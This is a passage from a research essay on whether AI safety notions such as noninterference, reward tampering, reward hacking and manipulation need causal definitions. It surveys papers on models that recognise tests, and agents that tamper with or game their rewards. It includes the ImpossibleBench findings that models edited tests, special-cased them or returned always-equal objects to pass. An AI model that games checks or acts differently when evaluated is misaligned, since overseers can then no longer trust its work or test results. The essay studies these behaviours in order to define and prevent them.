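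Outsiders can't reset Google's advertising system, so Tschantz and colleagues used statistics to test whether visiting car websites changes the advertisements a person sees. In each of 20 runs, they opened ten fresh browsers and picked five at random to visit sites found with searches such as "BMW buy", while the other five sat idle. All ten then collected up to 50 text advertisements each from a page of the *Times of India*, for a total of 9,832 across the 20 runs.

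One of their tests, a permutation test, counts the advertisements containing words such as "audi" or "vehicle" and subtracts the idle browsers' total from the total for the browsers that had visited car sites. If the visits had no effect, the labels "visited" and "idle" would be arbitrary. The researchers were equally likely to draw any of the 252 ways to split ten browsers into two labelled groups of five. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one, so it can't be lower than 1/252, or about 0.004.

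The p-value was below 0.05 in 18 of the 20 runs, and as low as possible in 13 of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with all ten browsers idle, the test gave one significant result, about as many as chance should produce in 20 runs. A chi-squared test, which treats every advertisement as an independent observation, was significant in all 20 original runs but also gave 12 false alarms with idle browsers. Advertisements shown to the same browser are related, so 50 of them are much weaker evidence than 50 separate browsers would be.

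The effect they found is a property of the combined system of Google and its advertisers. Google might have passed the browsing history to an advertiser who then placed a different bid, in which case Google's own software could still satisfy noninterference.

### Does a function need causes?

The opposing view is that an input-output map is a mathematical function, and functions need no causal interpretation. The function x² has the same value at 3 and −3 whether or not anyone sets x to those values. A program also determines a function, and a proof that its public outputs don't depend on its secret inputs is ordinary mathematics. Theorem 3 would then show only that noninterference has an interventional equivalent.

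Privacy researchers have had a similar argument. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) examine differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one entry in a database changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε = 0, it is noninterference. The definition refers only to the algorithm, yet researchers have disagreed in published papers about whether it assumes that different people's data are independent.

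Their example is a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who take part in a survey about a genetic disease. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they are the only participants, and the algorithm prints "common" with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 when zero, one or two of them report the disease, and "rare" otherwise. Changing one entry changes the probability of either output by at most a factor of 2, so the guarantee holds with e^ε = 2. Suppose also that both have the disease with probability 1/2, and otherwise neither does.

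If "changing an entry" means conditioning on a different value, the guarantee seems to fail. The probability of "common" is 3/4 given that Ada reports the disease and 1/4 given that she doesn't, a factor of 3, because her entry also reveals Byron's. If Ada's entry is instead set from outside, Byron's stays the same and the probabilities are 5/8 and 3/8, a factor of about 1.7, which is within the limit. Tschantz, Sen and Datta prove that the interventional version always follows from the guarantee, but the conditional-probability version requires independent data. The guarantee covers the data Ada hands over, not her health itself. If a scientist could have changed her disease status before Byron inherited it, both entries would have changed and the factor would be 3 again.

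Conditional probabilities are also undefined for inputs that never occur, as they were for the app that never varied. A definition can avoid this by conditioning on the whole database at once and requiring the limit to hold for every possible population. But that requirement makes sense for a working system only if its algorithm would stay the same when the data came from a different population. This is the same modularity assumption that interventions depend on.

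The two views classify every function in the same way, but they differ on claims that a particular running system computes a particular function. Tschantz and colleagues define q(i) as the output that the system "would produce upon receiving" i. For a machine in a clinic, this is a claim about what would happen if somebody sent it that input, even if nobody ever does. So although the property of the function is mathematical, the claim that the machine has it is interventional. Safety claims are about running systems, so applying an input-output definition to one still involves interventions.

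These interventions are mild, though, because they only set inputs. A tester can type a new prompt without changing the model's weights, so the difficulty with setting a user's preferences doesn't arise. Noninterference also requires no model of anything outside the machine, so it only partly supports the Causal Incentives Working Group's claim that safety concepts need a causal model of the world.

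A causal definition can cover events outside the machine if the property requires it. *Security Properties as Nested Causal Statements* (2021) treats an attacker's possible actions as interventions and requires that no desirable property fail because of what the attacker did or didn't do. In one of its examples, a government employee has permission to confirm that the government has met aliens, but a bribe must not be what makes him do it. The bribe is not an input to any computer, so no computer's input-output map covers it.

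### What the map leaves out

As the two tram worlds showed, a system's map doesn't determine what its outputs do to people. For a language model, the effect of a prompt depends on both the map and the readers' response. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether the ice on a lake is safe, and it reassures them 90% of the time and warns them 10% of the time. If 30% of people walk onto the ice after a reassuring answer and 10% after a warning, then 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28% of those who ask walk onto the ice. If the prompt affects people only through the answer, the general formula is

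$$P(\text{outcome} \mid do(\text{prompt})) = \sum_{\text{text}} P(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{outcome} \mid do(\text{text}))$$

The first factor can be read off the input-output map, but the second depends on the readers. The second factor also needs its do-operator, because people whose questions lead to reassuring answers may already have been more reckless.

One could count the readers as part of the system, just as the advertising experiment treated Google and its advertisers as one system. What people do would then be an output, and the input-output map would include the chatbot's effects. But nobody has a program for the readers or can return them to the state they were in before they read the answer. The developer is in the same position as the analyst who has only one run, and has to compare groups of people.

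A map for fixed weights also leaves out what further training would do. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that language models can pass standard black-box tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), yet become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking update. The paper attributes this to overparameterisation (having more adjustable weights than a model needs) and finds that larger models can contain more of this hidden behaviour.

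Two copies of a model can have identical input-output maps before a training update and different ones after it. Let the model's output be a × b × x, with a = b = 1 in one copy and a = 2, b = 0.5 in the other. Both copies output x for every input. In a training step that pushes the output down, each weight falls in proportion to the size of the other. With a step size of 0.1, the first copy's output becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × x = 0.81x and the second's becomes 1.95 × 0.3 × x = 0.585x. A definition could cover this difference by listing the update as another input, much as McLean did with programs.

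### Systems that can recognise a test

An evaluator of an AI system normally has only a record of tests from which to infer the map. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on this inference. An alignment hypothesis, in his terms, specifies how a model behaves after every possible history of interaction. His theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
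- The model's behaviour may depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested, such as a phrase in the prompt.
- There are two alignment hypotheses that agree on all the tested histories and differ on others.

The two hypotheses then give every possible test result the same probability, so no test of this kind can tell them apart. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, and the third already contains most of the conclusion. The important question is whether such pairs of hypotheses exist for real systems.

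Santos-Grueiro first illustrates the problem with simulated agents that have to cross a grid with lava and a bridge. The bridge always has visible guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. The other avoids it only when it sees guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

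He then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. After training on about 1,500 examples, it chose correctly every time on new prompts. But the behavior depended heavily on exact wording. When he reworded the announcements, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and usually gave no valid label. The experiment shows that a current model can hold such a policy, but he trained it to do so deliberately, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training produces one.

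The two agents on the grid have different input-output maps, because they respond differently to a bridge without guardrails. The theorem therefore counts against inferring safety from a finite record of tests, and leaves definitions based on the whole map untouched. Santos-Grueiro also proves a limit on how far a model's behaviour can change between testing and deployment. If the two are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ by at most

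$$\sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

where I(Z;R) is the mutual information, in natural units, between what the model sees (Z) and whether it is in a test or in deployment (R). If nothing it sees gives the test away, this is zero. If the guardrails are the only clue, they carry about 0.22 units, which allows a difference of up to 66 percentage points.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need to look at a model's internal computations. Another option, based on the work on noninterference, is to treat the sign of a test as the secret input and the model's behaviour as the public output. An evaluator could remove the guardrails from a random half of the test layouts, just as the advertising researchers sent a random half of their browsers to car websites. The agent that takes shortcuts would then fail in the test too. But the evaluator can only vary the signs she knows about, and Santos-Grueiro points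 out that a model might also infer where it is from prompt formatting, sampling settings or metadata.

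## Can reward tampering be defined from rewards and correlations?

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical case of reward tampering. A self-driving car gets a reward of 1 whenever its GPS receiver reports that it has reached its destination. The car finds a bug that makes the receiver report an arrival while the car is still parked at home, and it stops driving. Its reward log is 1, 1, 1, the same as for a car that took its passenger to work every morning.

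*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer storing a general AI agent's rewards is part of the agent's environment, so the agent can act on it as it can on anything else. This violates the assumption in reinforcement learning theory that rewards come from outside the world the agent acts on.

A definition of tampering has to separate it from honest success and from gaming, in which an agent collects unintended reward from a badly chosen reward function but leaves the reward process alone. Researchers often call both tampering and gaming "reward hacking". The difference matters because a better reward function would fix gaming but may do nothing to stop an agent that can rewrite that function.

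### Altering the reward function

A typical reward process has sensors that supply information about the world and a reward function, usually a computer program, that turns the information into a number. Designers rely on certain conditions to keep the program consistent with what they want, for example that nobody rewrites its code or falsifies the feedback that trains it. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

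Their influence diagram for this problem has a node for the reward function at each time step, beside the nodes for actions, states and rewards. Two kinds of path lead from an action to a later reward:

- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to earn its reward along the first path. The second path also passes the graphical test for control incentives, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper.

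A small gridworld illustrates this. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a board by walking into them, and the designers want diamonds in the goal area but no rocks. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Two tiles on the board hold the parameters, and each parameter flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on its tile. They start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user stands on the agent's direct route, and if the agent passes her, she corrects them to −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. The designers are relying on the agent not to walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

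Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and all three fit in the goal area. An ordinary reward-maximising agent walks around the user, steps once on the diamond tile so that both parameters are +1, and pushes everything into the goal area. It then gets a reward of 3 per step, although the result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 by the designers' standard.

### Optimising the current reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation. When the agent plans at time k, it scores all future states with the reward function it has at time k, and not with whatever function will be in place later. The quantity it maximises changes as follows:

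$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

In the gridworld, the agent no longer gains by flipping the diamond tile, because its current reward function gives −1 for a diamond and it plans with that value whatever the tile shows later. The diagram no longer has an arrow from the future reward function to the reward.

The later reward function still affects which states the agent ends up in by a longer path, because it determines what the agent will do later. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its current function, since it would stop gathering rocks after a correction. It therefore avoids the user as well as the tiles, and gathers rocks. Another kind of agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its current function, even though they won't. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it takes the direct route past her, has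 its parameters corrected and gathers the diamond.

| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives per step | Reward by the designers' standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Flips the diamond tile, gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, plans for later changes | Avoids the user, gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores later changes | Passes the user, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

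The only agent that does the intended task receives the lowest reward.

The result for the third agent depends on two assumptions: that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not future reward functions. The first assumption can fail if people can read the agent's reward function. The agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

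Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned the idea into a working training method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When the agent has an experience whose reward differs from what it expected, the method trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies with the agent's current estimate of reward and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower. The researchers tested the method on a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner exploited the switch. An agent trained with the new method did about as well on the real task as one trained on the true reward.

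But the method needs some initial experience without hacking. Opryshko and colleagues explain that the estimate otherwise can't distinguish progress from hacking. For the gridworlds, they collected this experience on boards from which they had removed the opportunity to cheat. They therefore supplied the distinction between tampering and success themselves, by changing the environment.

### Deceiving the reward function

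Input tampering leaves the reward function unchanged and feeds it false information, as the car with the GPS bug does. In the diagram, the path runs from the action to the link between world and sensor, then to the observation, then to the reward.

In a second gridworld, the agent and the reward function receive only a view of four tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The board has one real diamond, but the agent can fill all four tiles of its view with fake ones and then walk to the goal area.

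Optimising the current reward function doesn't help here, because it also rewards fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues discuss rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what the camera shows. An agent that has taped pictures to its own lens can still keep track of where the real diamond is. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

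In their definition, an agent tampers with the input if it changes the relationship between the relevant features of the world and the observation beyond its intended range. The agent may turn the camera but not cover it. A footnote explains the relationship as the effect that intervening on the feature would have on the input. For example, one could remove the real diamond from the goal area and check whether it disappears from the view. If a fake diamond covers the part of the lens that shows the goal area, the view stays the same.

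The relationship has to concern the relevant features, here the positions of the diamonds, rather than the whole state of the world, because a camera with a picture in front of it still shows part of the world, the picture, but may not show where the diamonds are.

### The same board without tampering

Everitt and colleagues note that tampering with the reward function can't be identified in a standard Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The model consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, but doesn't mark any part of the state as the reward function.

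If a games company sold the rocks-and-diamonds board as a puzzle, the player might be meant to discover that stepping on a tile makes diamonds valuable. The moves, the scores and the result of every possible intervention would be the same as before, but a player who stepped on the tile would be solving the puzzle rather than tampering. Even a complete causal model therefore doesn't determine whether an agent is tampering, unless somebody also specifies which part of the world is the reward process and how the designers meant it to work.

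That specification can be hard to give. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment has holes that let the agent bypass the challenge. It calls the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and environmental constraints together define the task. The causal definition of tampering has the same difficulty, and interventions don't remove it.

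### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking without a causal graph. A designer usually can't write down the true reward R, which captures what she wants, so she trains on a proxy R̃ that correlates with R in ordinary circumstances. For example, traffic engineers might reward a few self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles, because higher speeds mean shorter journeys when people drive normally.

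The "ordinary circumstances" come from a base policy, such as typical human driving. Let J(π, R) be the expected return of policy π, meaning its average reward with later steps discounted, and let σ stand for a standard deviation under the base policy. R̃ is a correlated proxy if, averaged over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0$$

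This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

In the traffic simulator, the trained car stopped on the slip road and blocked it. Traffic on the motorway sped up, which raised the average speed, but the drivers behind the car waited indefinitely.

The remedy is to penalise policies for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is large when a policy spends much of its time on things that are rare under the base policy. They prove that if π does only things that the base policy sometimes does, then

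$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The left side is the gain in true reward, which the developer can't observe. The right side contains only the proxy, the correlation and the divergence. Maximising the right side amounts to maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²).

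They tried this in five settings. The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
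| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

Training on the proxy alone produced reward hacking every time, and adding the penalty always prevented it. The penalty used for the figures in the table applies to differences from the base policy in both the actions a policy takes and the situations it reaches. A penalty that compared only the actions in each situation failed for insulin, where slightly smaller doses at every step add up to dangerous glucose levels.

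These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each setting. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way. Their method trains a policy to do well under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, but the developer still has to assume a value for that correlation.

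### Tampering and misspecification with the same numbers

The car on the slip road doesn't interfere with the reward process. The speed sensors are accurate, and the program averages the speeds as its designers intended. In the tomato setting, by contrast, the robot tampers with its input, earning proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The definition classifies both as reward hacking, so it doesn't distinguish tampering from a badly chosen reward.

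A more detailed correlational definition couldn't separate them from these rewards either. In a simplified garden example with invented numbers, a robot has three actions.

| Action | Share of time under base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the tomatoes | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Third action | 1% | 2 | 0 |

The base policy earns 0.52 in proxy reward and 0.50 in true reward, and the two rewards have a correlation of about 0.92. A robot that maximises the proxy always takes the third action, which lowers its true reward to 0, so its behaviour meets the definition of reward hacking.

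In one garden, the third action is standing under a sprinkler that wets the camera and makes dry plants look watered. In another, it is watering plastic tomatoes in the shop window, which the designer forgot to exclude. The first robot tampers with its input, while the second exploits an oversight. Every number in the table is the same for both, so any statistic computed only from the actions and the two rewards is also the same.

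An intervention distinguishes the two gardens. If somebody fits a wiper that keeps the camera lens clear, the third action earns a proxy reward of 0 in the first garden but still earns 2 in the second. The extra reward in the first garden therefore depended on the robot's effect on the camera.

One could instead add the state of the lens to the record and count a high reward with a wet lens as tampering. That would work in this garden, where only the robot's movements wet the lens. But suppose the robot always shelters under a tree when it rains, and the rain wets the lens. Sheltering is then correlated with a wet lens and a false reward, although the robot did nothing to the camera. As with the tram posts, the record alone doesn't show what the system caused.

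The definition can also miss tampering. With the penalty from above, λ is about 0.2, and the penalised scores are 0.52 for the base policy, 0.80 for always watering and 0.03 for always taking the third action. The highest-scoring policy waters the tomatoes about 92% of the time and takes the third action about 8% of the time, for a score of 0.85. Its true reward is 0.92, well above the base policy's 0.50, so the definition doesn't count it as reward hacking. Yet in the first garden this robot deceives its camera eight times as often as the base policy does. That may satisfy a developer who cares only about watered tomatoes, but it shouldn't satisfy one who wants to trust the robot's reports.

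If the base policy never took the third action, the correlation would be exactly 1, whatever that action did. Liu and colleagues call the correlation constraint "vacuous" for actions that the base policy never takes, and the guarantee doesn't cover policies that take them. This gap is especially serious for tampering, because a base policy that imitates ordinary behaviour is unlikely to rewrite the reward program.

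### Expected returns of policies nobody has run

The first part of the definition is observational, because someone who knew the true reward could calculate the correlation from a record of the base policy. The second part compares two expected returns, and once both policies have run, these are also averages over a record.

But a developer wants to know whether a proxy is hackable before she deploys a policy trained on it. J(π, R) is then the average true reward that would result if she installed π, or E[R | do(policy = π)]. To calculate it, she needs the probability of each next state for every situation and action that π might lead to, including those that have never occurred. As with input-output maps, a table of these probabilities is ordinary mathematics, but to say that it holds for a real garden or motorway is to make a claim about interventions.

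Other definitions without causal graphs have the same feature. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates one that Joar Skalse and co-authors proposed in 2022. Two reward functions are a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)>J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)<J_2(\pi')$$

In the garden, always taking the third action and always watering are such a pair of policies. Again, the comparison covers policies that may never run.

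So the only intervention these definitions refer to is replacing one policy with another. (A later section discusses whether treating the policy as one more recorded variable would avoid even that.) Developers can replace a policy easily, without a diagram of the reward process. But the definitions don't cover what happens if the camera is protected and the policy stays the same. The two gardens give the same expected returns under every policy and differ only under that kind of intervention.

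### Learning processes that an agent can't rig

An agent often learns its reward function from people while it is already acting, so it can earn more reward by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposes two conditions that would prevent this.

Let a history h be a sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process ρ assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R after each complete history. For example, "do what the customer finally asks for" is a learning process. Let e_ρ(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. An environment μ determines how the world responds to every sequence of actions, and the agent's prior ξ describes its initial beliefs about which environment it is in.

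The process is unriggable if, from any point h_m onwards, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy π the agent follows:

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)\quad\text{does not depend on }\pi$$

It is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function is a fact about the environment that the agent merely discovers. Formally, there has to be a rule η that gives each environment its own probabilities for reward functions, such that

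$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In the formula for uninfluenceability, only the agent's belief about the environment, P(μ | h_n, ξ), depends on the history. Averaged over everything the agent might observe, that belief equals its current belief, P(μ | h_m, ξ), whichever policy it follows. A doctor can choose a more informative test, but she can't expect any test to raise, on average, the probability she assigns to a disease. The expected reward function is therefore the same under every policy.

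### Asking a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever career that parent names. The reward is 10 if the child adopts banking and 1 if the child adopts medicine. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents would say.

| Child's beliefs about the parents | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Verdict |
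|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each names either career with equal probability, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. If asking the mother reduced the child's reward by 1 point regardless of the career, the child would still ask her, because doing so would give 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1.

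The first two rows contain the same probabilities, so they must differ in something else. Only the second set of beliefs allows an environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the process were uninfluenceable, η would give banking some fixed probability in this environment. But a child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking while this environment is still possible, so that probability must be 1. A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of medicine while the environment is still possible, so the probability must also be 0, and no η can satisfy both requirements.

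The average effect of asking one parent rather than the other is zero, but in this environment the choice of parent decides the career. The randomised trial of tram posts had the same structure, since half the users followed the post and half did the opposite. Unriggability is a condition on average effects, which are interventional. When each environment fixes both parents' answers, uninfluenceability also rules out effects that cancel out on average, so it is counterfactual.

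An agent can exploit such hidden effects. In another of their examples, an agent plays chess with the colour that a coin toss assigns, and is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. Whether or not it swaps, each colour has a 50% chance of being the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent swaps, it only has to lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

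Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where asking a parent takes a few moves. In one experiment, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent learned not to ask, because not asking left the question undecided and let it count half of the banker's reward. It went to the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure, but −0.1 by the doctor's reward. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

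### What the two conditions assume about causes

Unriggability has the same interventional content as an expected return, although Armstrong and colleagues describe it as an algebraic condition and its formula contains only sums of probabilities. The condition "does not depend on π" compares what would happen under every policy the agent could follow, though the agent will follow only one. A history's probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for the agent's actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Changing π changes the policy's probabilities and leaves the environment's alone, which is how an intervention works in a structural causal model.

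However, this content is in the prior, not directly in the world. The child's process is riggable if the child believes that the parents would disagree in a known way, even if they would in fact agree. An auditor could check the condition from the agent's model alone, without experiments on parents. But to know whether a deployed system could really steer its own training, she would need to know how people would respond to it.

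The conditions also miss some tampering and rule out some processes in which no tampering occurs. They concern how the agent comes to have its reward function, so an agent with a fixed function satisfies both even if it puts fake diamonds on its lens. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that lets people change the reward function at run time will almost certainly be riggable, even if the agent never takes advantage of it.

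Their remedy for a riggable process is explicitly counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write on a note an hour from now has a reason to write the note itself. They suggest telling it instead to maximise the reward that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but doing so doesn't change what the person would have written. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, Everitt and colleagues have a similar agent work out what its reward function would be if it had walked to the user and stayed there. It infers that the user would have chosen diamonds, and gathers them.

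### Telling cheating from success in trained models

This difficulty arises in practice when a language model is given a coding task and a set of tests, and passing the tests counts as success. A model that edits the tests can get the same pass as one that completes the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had overwritten the clock function that a scoring program used to time the model's work.

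In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated cheating from success without reading every transcript. They changed the tests to contradict the task description. For example, where a correct program should return 2, the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the description if the two conflicted and not to modify the tests. An honest solution must then fail, so every pass indicates cheating. For the larger software tasks, they checked this by running the known correct solutions against the altered tests and removing any task that a correct solution still passed.

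On those larger tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one altered result and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. The method is an intervention on the reward process because the researchers set the tests from outside, so that correct work could no longer pass.

A pass on an impossible task shows that the model cheated, but not whether it tampered. Zhong and colleagues found several methods in the transcripts. Some models edited the test files, which is tampering with the reward function. Others wrote programs that recognised the particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, which is closer to gaming because the tests ran as written. Others returned an object that compares as equal to anything, so that the test's comparison always succeeded, which resembles input tampering.

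In a further experiment, they restored the test files before scoring, much as the wiper kept the robot's lens clear, so edits to the files earned nothing. This worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Programs that recognised the test still passed, as expected of gaming. But so did objects that compare equal to everything, because restoring the files doesn't protect the comparison the tests rely on.

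## Can manipulation be defined by statistical dependence?

A recommender can keep people watching in more than one way, just as a coding model can pass its tests by solving the task or by rigging the tests. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender whose utility is 1 if the user watches what it shows her and 0 if she doesn't. Half of the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the recommender has inferred each user's preference from her past choices. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. A user watches anything that matches her taste, and every user watches addictive content.

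Two policies are optimal. The helpful policy shows comedy to comedy fans and drama to drama fans, while the addictive policy shows everybody addictive content. Everyone watches in both cases. Ward and colleagues then describe an intervention on the user's response, which replaces her with someone who watches only what matches her preference. This is the average utility of each policy with each kind of user:

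| | User whom addictive content tempts | User whom it does not tempt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful policy | 1 | 1 |
| Addictive policy | 1 | 0 |

### Which logs tell the two policies apart

A log of watch-time alone is the same for both policies. If the log also records what the recommender showed, an auditor can tell these two policies apart without an intervention, because one log is full of items labelled "addictive" and the other has none.

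But the label already describes an effect on people, and a real catalogue may identify each item only by a number. Suppose the log shows that everyone who is shown item 3 watches it, whatever their taste. Item 3 might be an endless reel of cliffhangers that people find hard to leave, or a nature film that comedy and drama fans both enjoy. The log of preferences, items and watch-time would be the same in both cases. The effect of showing the item would also be the same, P(watch | do(item 3)) = 1, so randomly assigning items would not reveal which kind of item it is.

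The reel and the film differ in how people would respond if leaving were easier. A developer could test this by pausing playback every ten minutes and asking whether the user wants to go on. If 95% of the film's viewers continue but only 20% of the reel's viewers do, the reel was keeping many people watching who would rather have stopped. A log could provide the same evidence without an experiment if the connection sometimes dropped at random. Both methods show what users do when playback is interrupted, which the original log did not record.

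The example also shows that influence on behaviour is too broad a test for manipulation. Both policies cause people to watch, so if only one manipulates them, the difference lies in how the policies cause people to watch.

### Holding preferences at a baseline

The users in this example have fixed tastes, but much of the worry about recommenders is that they change people's tastes to make those people easier to please. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, such a recommender has an instrumental control incentive on its users' tastes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat an agent as intentionally influencing a variable if it has this incentive on the variable and does influence it. On that view, removing the incentive prevents intentional influence on users' tastes.

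Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to decide which beliefs its recommender should reward. The researchers train the agent as if its action had no effect on preferences, instead of rewarding some preferences over others.

Let Z be the user's preferences and U the agent's total utility. Let a be an action under consideration, π the policy that the agent will follow afterwards, and ā a default action. Z_a stands for the preferences that would result from a, and Z_ā for those that would result from the default. The objective changes as follows:

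$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_a}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

The agent still gets credit for all other effects of its action. This objective is path-specific because it counts effects along some causal paths and ignores effects that run through Z.

For example, suppose a polarising post gets 3 clicks today and narrows the user's taste, so that she clicks 6 times tomorrow. A mild post gets 4 clicks today and doesn't change her taste, so she clicks 3 times tomorrow. The default is the mild post.

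| Post | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Ordinary total | Total with taste at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Mild | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

An ordinary recommender shows the polarising post, while one with the path-specific objective shows the mild post.

Several remedies for reward tampering turn out to be special cases. Current-reward-function optimisation, for instance, treats the reward function as the delicate part and holds it at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the baseline: simulate what preferences would become under a trusted policy, use a rule for how they normally drift, or freeze them as they are now. (A later section discusses how much depends on this choice.)

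Suppose a good post makes the user more loyal, so that she visits more often. Extra visits bring clicks directly, but they also expose her to more posts, which change her taste. The objective counts the direct clicks but not those caused by the change in taste. Calculating it requires knowing how many clicks she would make if she were as loyal as the post made her, but her taste had developed as if she had only the loyalty the default would have given her. No experiment can put one user in both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot determine these path-specific effects without further assumptions, though a designer can compute them in a simulation. The definition is therefore counterfactual and needs more than the results of interventions.

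### Not influencing and not trying to influence

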